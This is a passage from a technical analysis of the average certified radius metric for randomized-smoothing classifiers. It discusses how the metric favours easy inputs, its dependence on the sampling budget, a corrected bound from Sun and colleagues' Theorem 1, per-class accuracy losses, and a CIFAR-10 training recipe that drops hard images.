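| 0.5 to 0.9 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 18% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Most of this network's ACR comes from the range below 0.9, so the average reflects more than the easiest inputs. But half of the ACR that a better training method could still gain lies above 0.99. Designers who tune a method for ACR therefore have good reason to make the network almost certain about inputs it already classifies well.

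### Gains below one half

Raising an input's p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing to ACR. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gradient of ACR provides no signal for improving such inputs. This is true of ACR alone, which is why MACER also needs a cross-entropy term.

The alternatives to ACR have the same limitation. Plain accuracy also doesn't change when p_A rises from 0.1 to 0.49. Certified accuracy at radius r changes only when an input's p_A crosses Φ(r/σ), so nearly all changes in p_A, whether above or below one half, don't affect it. When p_A rises just above one half, plain accuracy counts the input as fully correct, while ACR counts only a radius near zero. ACR is therefore much less sensitive than plain accuracy to whether the model gets borderline inputs right.

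The cutoff at one half comes from the one-sided certificate. The two-label form can give a positive radius to an input without a majority label, and Delattre and colleagues note that it helps most at high noise levels, where the probabilities are spread over more labels. If p_A is 0.4 and the runner-up has 0.3, moving 0.05 from the runner-up to the correct label roughly doubles the two-label radius. An ACR computed with this form would rise with some increases in p_A below one half, but inputs on which a wrong label leads would still contribute zero.

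### Is p_A the right scale?

The comparison between easy and hard inputs treats every gain of 0.01 in p_A as equal progress, but other scales measure progress differently. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of the base classifier's errors on noisy copies of the input, while going from 0.5 to 0.76 removes about half of them. Both steps increase the radius by roughly the same amount, but the first is twice as large in log-odds, the scale on which a network's logits act.

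This weakens Sun and colleagues' inference that improving easy inputs is much more efficient for a training algorithm that aims at a high ACR. The formula for the radius can't establish that, because it gives how much the radius grows when p_A rises but not how hard it is to raise p_A. That difficulty depends on the network and the data, and only experiments can measure it.

The formula shows how much an outcome contributes to ACR, regardless of how hard it was to achieve. Losing the correct prediction on an input with a p_A of 0.6 reduces that input's certified radius from 0.25σ to zero. Raising another input's p_A from 0.99 to 0.995 offsets the loss. Anyone who uses ACR to choose between models accepts this trade, though most users would probably reject it if they saw it described this way.

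### The certification budget can change the order

ACR also depends on how many noisy copies the certification uses. Consider a problem with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier returns the first class for every input. It is right on half of the inputs, and on those every noisy copy gets the correct label. Another classifier is right on every input, always with a p_A of 0.9. Assuming that exactly 90% of its copies come out right, the two get these ACRs:

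| N | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

The order changes twice as N grows, and the constant classifier ends up ahead. With 50 copies, getting all of them correct gives a lower bound of 0.871 on p_A, while getting 45 correct gives only 0.707. This allowance for sampling error is large enough to put the second classifier behind. As N grows, the allowance shrinks and the second classifier moves ahead. The constant classifier later overtakes it, because the second classifier's radius can never exceed its true value of 1.28, while the constant classifier's certified radius has no upper limit. If the number of correct copies varies at random, as it would in practice, the changes happen at slightly different values of N, but there are still two.

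Neither classifier changes from row to row. The constant classifier is robust at every distance, and a larger budget only increases the radius that can be certified.

The effect on ordinary inputs is less dramatic. Seferis and colleagues approximate the average radius that N copies certify for an input as

R ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − z · √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N))

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. They find that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly costs about 20% of the radius. Their approximation breaks down when N is small or p_A is very close to 1, so the following radii, in units of σ, use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound and the expected number of correct copies:

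| p_A | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 0.999 | 2.36 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 3.81 |

The easiest inputs lose the most certified radius when fewer copies are used per prediction. With 1,000 copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38σ, about half of what it adds with 100,000. ACR therefore weights easy inputs more heavily as the number of copies grows. A model that leads on ACR because its p_A is close to 1 on many inputs may lose its lead if its users can run only a few hundred copies per prediction.

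Papers certify with the same N and α, so their rankings are consistent for that budget. The budget also affects certified accuracy. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives the average drop in certified accuracy from using fewer copies, and shows that the drop at any particular radius depends on the model and the dataset.

### Theorem 1

Sun and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any bound M and any permitted error probability α, some constant classifier has an ACR above M if the certification budget is large enough.

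The proof is short. Suppose the problem has K classes. The most common class must make up at least 1/K of the test set, since otherwise the shares of all the classes would add up to less than 1. Let the classifier return this class for every input. On each input that belongs to the class, all N copies get the correct label, and certification gives it the ceiling radius σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). All other inputs count as zero. So

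ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so the ACR eventually exceeds any M.

To find how many copies this takes, require the right-hand side to be greater than M. That means α^(1/N) > Φ(MK/σ). Taking logarithms gives (log α)/N > log Φ(MK/σ), and since both logarithms are negative,

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ)

The paper prints this fraction upside down, with log α in the denominator, then rounds it up and adds 1. The printed version fails for two classes with M = 1, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, where log Φ(2) is −0.0230 and log α is −6.908. The corrected formula gives 300.2, so 301 copies are enough, but the printed formula gives 2. With two copies, the lower confidence bound on p_A is only 0.032, so certification abstains on every input and the ACR is zero. No input can get a certificate at this α with fewer than ten copies. The mistake doesn't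 affect the theorem, which is only that some sufficient N exists.

It doesn't show how large N has to be. When the ratio MK/σ is large, log Φ(MK/σ) is almost exactly minus the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds MK/σ, and this probability shrinks faster than exponentially as the ratio grows. With ten balanced classes instead of two, and the same M and σ, the constant classifier needs a radius of 10 on each input it gets right. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so N must be about 10²⁴. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image. At that rate, certifying a single image would take about four trillion years.

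At the usual budget of 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR on ten balanced classes is one tenth of the ceiling, or 0.38σ:

| σ | Constant classifier | Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.486 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.562 |
| 1.0 | 0.381 | 0.534 |

Ranking methods by ACR on these benchmarks would not make a constant classifier look good, because it scores below the simplest baseline at every noise level. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it would score only 0.004σ.

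Raising the noise level also gives the constant classifier a high score, and it takes much less computation than using extra copies. The classifier's ACR is proportional to σ, so on ten classes it reaches 1.0 at σ = 2.6 with the usual budget. For trained networks, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the average certified radius rises with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls, because too much noise makes the smoothed classifier lose some of its decision regions. The Gaussian-trained networks in the table follow the same pattern. If their ACR doesn't recover at higher noise, the constant classifier will have overtaken them by σ = 1.5, where its ACR is 0.57.

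Comparing methods at a fixed σ of 1.0 or less avoids this problem, but choosing σ to maximize the average does not. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies networks that predict angles, picks the noise level for each method that gives the largest area under its certified accuracy curve. For a classifier, this area is the ACR, so choosing σ this way would favour constant predictions if the search included high enough noise levels.

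The other exception is problems with two classes, where the constant classifier scores 1.9σ at the usual budget. A classifier that is right on every input needs a p_A of about 0.97 on all of them to match that score. Unequal classes make the problem worse. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tries to avoid it by reporting certified accuracy, on the grounds that a classifier that predicts the majority class under noise can score well only if its predictions are also correct and certified. But ACR has the same two requirements, and a constant classifier can meet them on many inputs. If 90% of the traffic is harmless, a classifier that calls everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius up to the ceiling. Plotting certified accuracy against radius would at least make a reader suspicious, because the curve would be flat,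 and a single average would hide that.

### When is it reasonable to value distance linearly?

There are good arguments for ACR. When an easy input's p_A goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the radius it gains is a real guarantee. A perturbation of 2.5σ, which might have changed the prediction before, now provably can't. The certificate is also tight, so the radius rises steeply near p_A = 1 because of the Gaussian noise, and ACR only averages the resulting distances. A metric that gave equal credit for equal gains in p_A would have to value some distances more than others.

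Unlike ACR, certified accuracy at a single radius requires someone to choose that radius, and designers can tune a method to do well there. It also ignores how far an input's certified radius is from the chosen one. If an input's certified radius grows from 0.6 to 1.4, certified accuracy at 0.5 and at 1.5 stays the same.

ACR has an exact interpretation as a probability. Suppose the size of the perturbation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a limit L, which is no smaller than the largest certified radius. A correctly classified input with radius R then has a guaranteed prediction with probability R/L, and the average of this probability over the test set is ACR/L. For the Gaussian-trained network with an ACR of 0.562 at σ = 0.5, and L = 1.9, a random test image has about a 30% chance of a guaranteed correct prediction. Ranking models by ACR is right for someone who expects perturbation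 sizes to follow this uniform distribution and cares equally about every input.

Which model protects more cases can depend on L, the upper limit on perturbation size. Suppose model A certifies 70% of inputs at a radius of exactly 0.5, model B certifies 40% at 1.2, and neither classifies any other input correctly. Their ACRs are 0.35 and 0.48. If perturbation sizes are uniformly distributed up to 1.9, A protects 18% of cases and B protects 25%. If they only go up to 0.5, A protects 70% and B protects 40%. The two models protect the same share when L is 0.875. Below that limit, A protects more cases even though B has the higher ACR.

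A uniform distribution is a sensible default for a general benchmark, where nobody knows what perturbations a future user will face. It is harder to defend for a deployed system, because an attacker uses the largest perturbation the situation allows, such as the largest change a person won't notice, rather than a random size. In that case a single radius matters, and robustness beyond it has no value. Zhai and colleagues began with this aim, stating their goal as a classifier that is robust with high probability at a given perturbation size ε. At σ = 1.0, certified radii can reach 3.8, not far from the distance of 5 at which Jeong, Park and colleagues found that some altered CIFAR-10 images looked like another class. A constant prediction at such distances may not be desirable.

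Using ACR to compare models also assumes that a gain on one input can compensate for a loss on another. Even if tripling the radius for one image makes it worth exactly three times as much to that image's owner, it does nothing for the owner of an image that the model now gets wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but consistently fails to learn some difficult faces. If each person relies on the system to recognize their own face, extra robustness for the easy faces doesn't help the people with difficult ones. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate will target the faces with the smallest radii, regardless of the average.

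## What existing training methods do to hard inputs

ACR can reward a model that gets worse on hard inputs, but that doesn't prove that trained models do get worse on them. Sun and colleagues tested this by certifying networks from six published training methods in the same way, with N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. They used the networks that each method's inventors had released, where these existed, and otherwise retrained with the original settings. Gaussian training got four noisy copies of each image. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy in percent:

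| σ | Method | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Overtakes Gaussian training at p_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian training | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | |
| 0.25 | MACER | 0.529 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.547 | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0.81 |
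| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.543 | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 9.4 | |
| 0.5 | MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 19.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 19.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 22.6 | 0.69 |
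| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 27.1 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian training | 0.534 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 13.1 | |
| 1.0 | MACER | 0.760 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 22.9 | 0.66 |
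| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 0.788 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 23.9 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 0.68 |

The last column is an estimate from the published accuracies, made by converting the radius where two curves cross into a value of p_A. Below that value Gaussian training has the larger share of inputs, and above it the other method does. In Sun and colleagues' plots, Gaussian training is likewise ahead of every other method from p_A = 0.5 to about 0.65.

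At every noise level, Gaussian training has the lowest ACR and the highest plain accuracy. It beats MACER in plain accuracy by 2.6 points at σ = 0.25 and by 12 points at σ = 1.0. It leads at σ = 0.25 only because it uses four noisy copies, which the baseline in the original MACER paper did not. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training with a single copy still has the highest plain accuracy, at 65.7%, but it beats SmoothAdv by only 0.4 points.

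These losses barely affect ACR. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has 6.4 points less plain accuracy than Gaussian training. Its lower accuracy up to the radius where the two curves cross lowers its ACR by about 0.009, while its gains at larger radii add about 0.204. ACR can also hide large differences between the specialized methods. MACER and Consistency have practically the same ACR at σ = 1.0, but Consistency classifies six more images in every hundred correctly.

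Some later methods raised ACR over earlier ones without losing certified accuracy at any listed radius. CAT-RS is more accurate than SmoothMix at every listed radius for σ = 0.5 and 1.0, and more accurate than SmoothAdv and Consistency at every listed radius for σ = 0.25. All of these methods are still less accurate than Gaussian training.

### Fewer inputs in the middle

The same accuracies show how each method changes the distribution of p_A. A certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, for example, corresponds to a p_A of 0.84. Ignoring sampling error, the test images at this noise level divide as follows (in percent):

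| Method | p_A below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.977 | 0.977 to 0.9987 | Above 0.9987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 31.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 35.3 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 34.7 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| Consistency | 35.9 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 39.4 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 37.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 27.1 |

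Gaussian training leaves 45% of the images with a p_A between 0.5 and 0.977, and CAT-RS leaves 24%. Most of the difference is above 0.977, where CAT-RS has nearly three times as many images, but some is below 0.5. Sun and colleagues' plots also cover the range below 0.5 and show that the specialized methods have more inputs with a p_A close to zero. An input whose p_A falls from 0.4 to 0 loses no certified radius, but the network now mislabels nearly every noisy copy of it, whereas before it classified a fair share of them correctly.

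These distributions count images without tracking individual ones. At least 6.4% of the test images must be classified correctly under Gaussian training and misclassified under CAT-RS, but the share could be much higher if CAT-RS also corrected many others. Inputs that are hard for one network also need not be hard for another. Sun and colleagues compare only the totals, and showing whether a method lowers p_A for particular images would require comparing it image by image.

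Sun and colleagues state that the same results hold on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. SmoothAdv, Consistency and SmoothMix have lower plain accuracy than Gaussian training wherever they were tested, by 1.4 to 4 points. With the usual 500 test images, a difference of two points could easily be chance. CAT-RS at σ = 1.0 is an exception, because it matches or beats Gaussian training at every listed radius. The claim that every existing method gets worse on hard inputs is therefore too strong. It might hold against a better Gaussian baseline, since Sun and colleagues mention using the four noisy copies for Gaussian training only on CIFAR-10.

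### Gradient norms

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure how much weight each method puts on easy and hard inputs during training. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, they computed the gradient that each input contributes to the network's weights, and averaged its length (its l2 norm) over easy inputs and over hard ones:

| Method | ACR | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Easy / hard | Easy / hard, whole groups |
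|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.56 | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.68 | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| SmoothMix | 0.74 | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.76 | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 7.1 |

By their own ratio, only CAT-RS prioritizes easy inputs over hard ones, although they conclude that the specialized methods do. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix treat the two groups about equally, and Consistency still gives hard inputs the larger gradients. All of these methods favour easy inputs more than Gaussian training does.

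The last column, which is not from their paper, multiplies each average by the group's share of the test set, because a group's influence also depends on its size. By this measure, easy inputs already supply half of the total under Gaussian training. The order of the methods stays the same.

Gradient length is an imperfect measure of how much attention training gives an input, because it ignores direction. Many long gradients that point in different directions largely cancel, so they can have less combined effect than short ones that point the same way. Near the end of training, the gradients of all inputs sum to roughly zero, so the summed gradients of the easy and hard groups are about equal in size and opposite in direction, whatever the average gradient length in each group. The gradients were also measured on trained networks. Under cross-entropy, an input has a small gradient once the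 network has learned it, so a small value can be the result of a lot of attention earlier in training. For CAT-RS, at least, the large ratio is believable because the loss is designed to give low-confidence inputs less weight and adds a worst-case term for confident ones.

Five methods provide very little evidence that this weighting produces a high ACR. Gaussian training has the lowest ratio and the lowest ACR, and CAT-RS has the highest of both, but SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than Consistency and SmoothMix and a lower ACR than either. The rank correlation between ratio and ACR is 0.7, and random orderings of five methods would produce a correlation at least that high 12% of the time. The methods also differ in many other ways. A better test would be to vary a single setting, such as the weight of MACER's hinge, and check whether ratio and ACR rise together. Sun and colleagues didn't measure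 MACER, even though its loss is the closest of the six to ACR.

### Did the metric cause the losses?

Sun and colleagues believe that ACR has biased the development of training methods. In their survey of 13 papers, ten customized the model and claimed the best results, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone. This supports the part of their view about how researchers present results.

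The other three improved certified accuracy at every radius. One trained an ensemble of networks, one pre-trained its network to remove noise, and one put a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a denoiser. Only the ensemble paper reported ACR. A paper without ACR has to base its claim on something else, and leading at every radius is the obvious choice, so these results don't establish that researchers who ignore ACR build models that do better at every radius. The survey shows that ACR was enough to claim progress, but it can't show that anyone would have designed a different method under another metric.

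The alternative explanation is that training for large radii lowers accuracy at small ones, whichever metric researchers use. SmoothAdv is a useful test because it dates from June 2019, before anyone ranked methods by ACR. Salman and colleagues aimed to minimize the worst-case loss in a neighbourhood around each input, yet their method still loses the most plain accuracy at σ = 0.25 (7.9 points). However, later papers chose which of the released networks would represent SmoothAdv, and Zhai and colleagues chose by ACR, so the metric may still have influenced this result.

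In later work, Jeong and Shin presented their consistency penalty as a way to control the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. Jeong and colleagues wrote that making the classifier more robust on one input can reduce its accuracy on others, and they built CAT-RS to exploit this trade-off.

Part of the trade-off comes from smoothing itself. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) attribute this to using one noise level for all inputs. With a fixed classifier and a diffusion denoiser, they found that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely from image to image. Their remedy uses two smoothed classifiers. One predicts a suitable noise level for the input, along with a radius within which that prediction cannot change, and the other classifies the image at that noise level. The final certificate is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified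 radii, and each step gets half of the permitted error probability α. On CIFAR-10, this method did well at both small and large radii, which they say no single noise level can do, but it took about 60% more computation per prediction. Their explanation concerns the choice of σ, so it doesn't account for CAT-RS having lower plain accuracy than Gaussian training at the same σ.

Training for the radius doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. At σ = 0.5, a moderate weight on MACER's hinge improved certified accuracy at every radius, but Zhai and colleagues chose a higher weight, which lowered plain accuracy and slightly raised ACR. So both explanations are probably partly right. The trade-off existed before ACR, and ACR then led researchers to give up more plain accuracy than they would have under a metric that gave it more weight.

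### Which classes lose

A loss on hard inputs matters more if it falls mainly on certain classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* shows that smoothing can shrink a class's decision region, the set of inputs that receive its label, and can even eliminate it. Suppose the base classifier assigns a class to a ball of radius R in d dimensions and to nothing else. A Gaussian noise vector has a length close to σ√d. Once σ exceeds about R/√d, even an input at the centre of the ball has most of its noisy copies outside, so no input can be certified for that class. For R = 1 and d = 50, this threshold is 0.141, the value that the paper finds numerically.

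Images with d coordinates between 0 and 1 all fit in a ball of radius √d/2. If a class's region stays within that ball, the class loses all its certificates above a noise level σ of about 0.5 when d is large (the paper proves a bound of 0.71 for any d). Training with noise helps because it teaches the network to label noisy images outside this ball. Without this training, smoothing a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 left more than three quarters of the classes with zero accuracy and one class with 98%.

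Even after training with noise, accuracy differs widely between classes. At σ = 0.12, the worst class had an accuracy of 68% and the best 93%, but at σ = 1.0 the figures were 21% and 73%. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy at σ = 1.0 only from 22% to 28%, and using 50 copies lowered it to 3%. The paper presents this drop as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise augmentation. A failed training run seems more likely, since extra copies only make the estimate of the same loss more accurate. All of these networks had ordinary Gaussian training, so the inequality exists even without training aimed at enlarging the radius.

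Whether such methods make it worse is less clear. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, measured certified accuracy by class for Gaussian training and SmoothAdv, though not for the other methods. On CIFAR-10 they found (in percent):

| σ | Radius | Gaussian, overall | SmoothAdv, overall | Gaussian, worst class | SmoothAdv, worst class |
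|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8 | 50.0 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 36 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 2 | 2 |

At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, SmoothAdv and Gaussian training have the same overall certified accuracy, but SmoothAdv's is ten points lower in the worst class. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy is almost eight points higher overall but no higher in the worst class. This is consistent with the gains going to classes that were already easy. However, Jin and colleagues certified only 50 images per class, so a ten-point difference is only five images, and at σ = 0.25 SmoothAdv does no worse than Gaussian training in the worst class.

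Some classes are probably hard for reasons that have little to do with smoothing. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* reports the lowest accuracy for cats. *GF-Score* (2026), which uses a different measure of robustness, finds that cats are also the worst class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models it compares.

Training can still help the worst class. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs with an extra penalty on the confusions between classes that contribute most to the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. This eigenvalue bounds the worst class's error. For SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, the worst class rose from 26% to 38%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at about 60%. In their other CIFAR-10 tests, the worst class gained 2 to 10 points wherever the noise level allowed a certificate, with almost no change overall. The samples are small, but they suggest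 that much of the worst class's deficit can be avoided without giving up robustness elsewhere.

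## Raising the average by training on easy inputs

If ACR mainly rewards gains on easy inputs, a network should score well even when its training neglects the hard ones. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training, each meant to focus it more on images that the network already classifies well. On CIFAR-10, their network matched the best earlier ACR at two noise levels and clearly beat it at the third. But it was much less accurate at small radii than a network trained with the Gaussian method. Their ablation suggests that ignoring the hardest training images causes little of that drop in accuracy.

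### The procedure

The settings below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with 150 epochs in total.

1. For the first 70 epochs, use ordinary Gaussian training with four noisy copies of each image.
2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of every training image. Permanently drop each image whose estimated p_A is below 0.4.
3. Give each remaining image a weight based on its approximate certified radius, and update the weights every ten epochs.
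4. In each epoch, draw as many images as the original training set contained, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Training then takes the same number of gradient steps as before.
5. Draw four noise vectors for each of these images. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, alter the noise in small steps, without changing its length, until the network makes a mistake or six steps are used up.
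6. Minimize the ordinary cross-entropy on the resulting copies.

At the other two noise levels, the first stage lasts 60 epochs. The threshold for dropping an image is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at σ = 1.0.

Dropping the hard images does not directly lower ACR, since an input with p_A below one half has a radius of zero. It can have a large effect on training, however, because these images produce the largest gradients under Gaussian training. When Sun and colleagues dropped images at epoch 50 instead of 70, accuracy fell at every radius, which they attributed to losing images that would have become easy later. The learning rate is first reduced at epoch 50, so many images had probably not reached their final p_A by then.

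### The weight of one image

The weight in step 3 is

w = max(1, Φ⁻¹(p̂) / Φ⁻¹(0.75))

Here p̂ is a lower confidence bound on p_A, calculated as in certification but from only 16 noisy copies and with α = 0.1. If the network classifies all 16 correctly, p̂ = 0.1^(1/16) = 0.866. Since Φ⁻¹(0.866) = 1.108 and Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674, the weight is 1.108/0.674 = 1.64. With one mistake, p̂ falls to 0.778 and the weight to 1.13. With two mistakes, p̂ is about 0.70 and the ratio is below 1, so the weight takes its minimum value of 1.

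So only three weights are possible. Sun and colleagues chose 0.75 as the lowest probability with a positive radius at this budget, which matches 12 correct copies out of 16, the lowest count that gives a positive radius. But the formula compares 0.75 with the confidence bound, which is lower than the observed share of correct copies, so images with 12 to 14 correct copies get the same weight as images with no certified radius.

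The reweighting favors easy images less strongly than maximizing ACR directly would. Averaged over the random draws, an image with a p_A of 0.9 has a weight of 1.16 and one with a p_A of 0.99 has a weight of 1.57, whereas the radius rises more than six times as steeply with p_A at 0.99 as at 0.9. The weight depends on the size of the radius, not on how much the radius would grow if p_A improved.

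To illustrate how dropping and reweighting combine, suppose a training set has 100 images and step 2 drops 20 of them. Of the remaining 80, 30 have a weight of 1.64, 10 have 1.13 and 40 have 1, for a total weight of 100.5. In an epoch of 100 draws, an image with a weight of 1.64 is drawn 1.63 times on average, and an image with a weight of 1 is drawn 0.995 times, almost exactly as often as before. The draws that would have gone to the dropped images go to the easiest images instead.

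### Noise of the same length

The third change deals with the shortage of errors on easy images, which CAT-RS also addresses. An image with a p_A of 0.999 gets 320 noisy copies over the remaining 80 epochs, and the network has a good chance of labeling all of them correctly.

Step 5 therefore looks for an error close to each random noise vector. Each gradient step moves the noise in a direction that increases the loss, then scales it back to its original length. Sun and colleagues justify keeping the length fixed with a small theorem. The density of the Gaussian noise at a vector δ is proportional to exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the length of δ, so the altered noise vector is as likely as the original.

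That keeps training away from vectors that would almost never occur, but the altered vectors still aren't a fair sample of Gaussian noise, because the search picks out the ones that cause errors. This doesn't affect the certificate, since certification draws fresh random noise.

The search can move the noise by at most 3σ at the two lower noise levels and 2σ at σ = 1.0. These distances are small compared with a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10, which is about 55σ long, but they can be enough to cross the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, a typical noisy copy is about as far from it as the certified radius. A search that can move 3σ would find an error for about 84% of the copies of an image with a radius of 2σ.

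The search does not change copies that the network already misclassifies. Sun and colleagues measured gradient lengths before and after the search. It made the gradients of easy inputs much longer but did not change those of hard ones.

This change resembles the searches in SmoothAdv and CAT-RS. CAT-RS applies its worst-case loss only to the worst of the four copies, whereas Sun and colleagues stop each search at the first error and train on all four. Their recipe has simpler parts than CAT-RS, but it doesn't take much less compute than an adversarial method, because each search step needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

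### How high the average gets

Sun and colleagues compared their ACRs on CIFAR-10 with those of CAT-RS, the best earlier method, and repeated their own training with three random seeds:

| σ | CAT-RS | New method, main result | New method, mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Training images dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.5613 | 0.0022 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.7587 | 0.0011 | 20% |
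| 1.0 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.8434 | 0.0003 | 42% |

The claim to the best ACR clearly holds only at σ = 1.0, where the lead of 0.028 is much larger than the variation between runs and about four times the sampling error on the full test set. At σ = 0.25, the mean of the three runs is slightly below CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, the lead is less than 0.002. A tie would still support the argument, because it would show that a network can match the best published ACR even when training leaves out a fifth of the images after epoch 70.

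The most striking result is at σ = 1.0, where training omits about 21,000 of the 50,000 images in the last 90 epochs and still achieves the highest ACR of any method compared.

The averages hide how accuracy varies with radius. At σ = 0.5, the new network classifies 59.3% of the test images correctly, the lowest figure of the methods compared and 9.4 points below Gaussian training. Its certified accuracy is lower than that of CAT-RS up to radius 0.75 and higher from 1.0 on. At 1.75, it certifies 23.0% of the images, against 20.6% for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25, the two methods are about equal at every listed radius.

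On ImageNet, the new method achieved 94.6%, 96.5% and 85.2% of the best method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. If the baselines are the published 0.875 for Gaussian training and 1.071 for CAT-RS, the last figure corresponds to an ACR of about 1.04, level with SmoothAdv. The shortfall of 0.03 from CAT-RS could easily be due to chance with the usual 500 test images.

The ImageNet experiment also tests a different recipe. To save time, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting. They used a separate network, already trained with Gaussian noise, to estimate each image's p_A from 50 noisy copies, and dropped the hard images from the first epoch onward. The thresholds were much lower, at 0.2 for the two lower noise levels and 0.1 for σ = 1.0. Images with p_A well below one half could therefore stay in the training set, so this experiment is weaker evidence about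 ignoring hard inputs than the one on CIFAR-10.

### Which change lowers accuracy

Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with every combination of the three changes. "Search" in this table is the search for noise that causes an error, and plain accuracy is in percent:

| Changes | ACR, σ = 0.25 | Plain accuracy | ACR, σ = 0.5 | Plain accuracy | ACR, σ = 1.0 | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
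| None (Gaussian training) | 0.486 | 81.3 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 0.534 | 51.5 |
| Drop | 0.515 | 81.2 | 0.627 | 68.4 | 0.665 | 46.8 |
| Reweight | 0.512 | 81.3 | 0.662 | 68.1 | 0.695 | 49.9 |
| Search | 0.537 | 76.7 | 0.701 | 63.4 | 0.690 | 47.3 |
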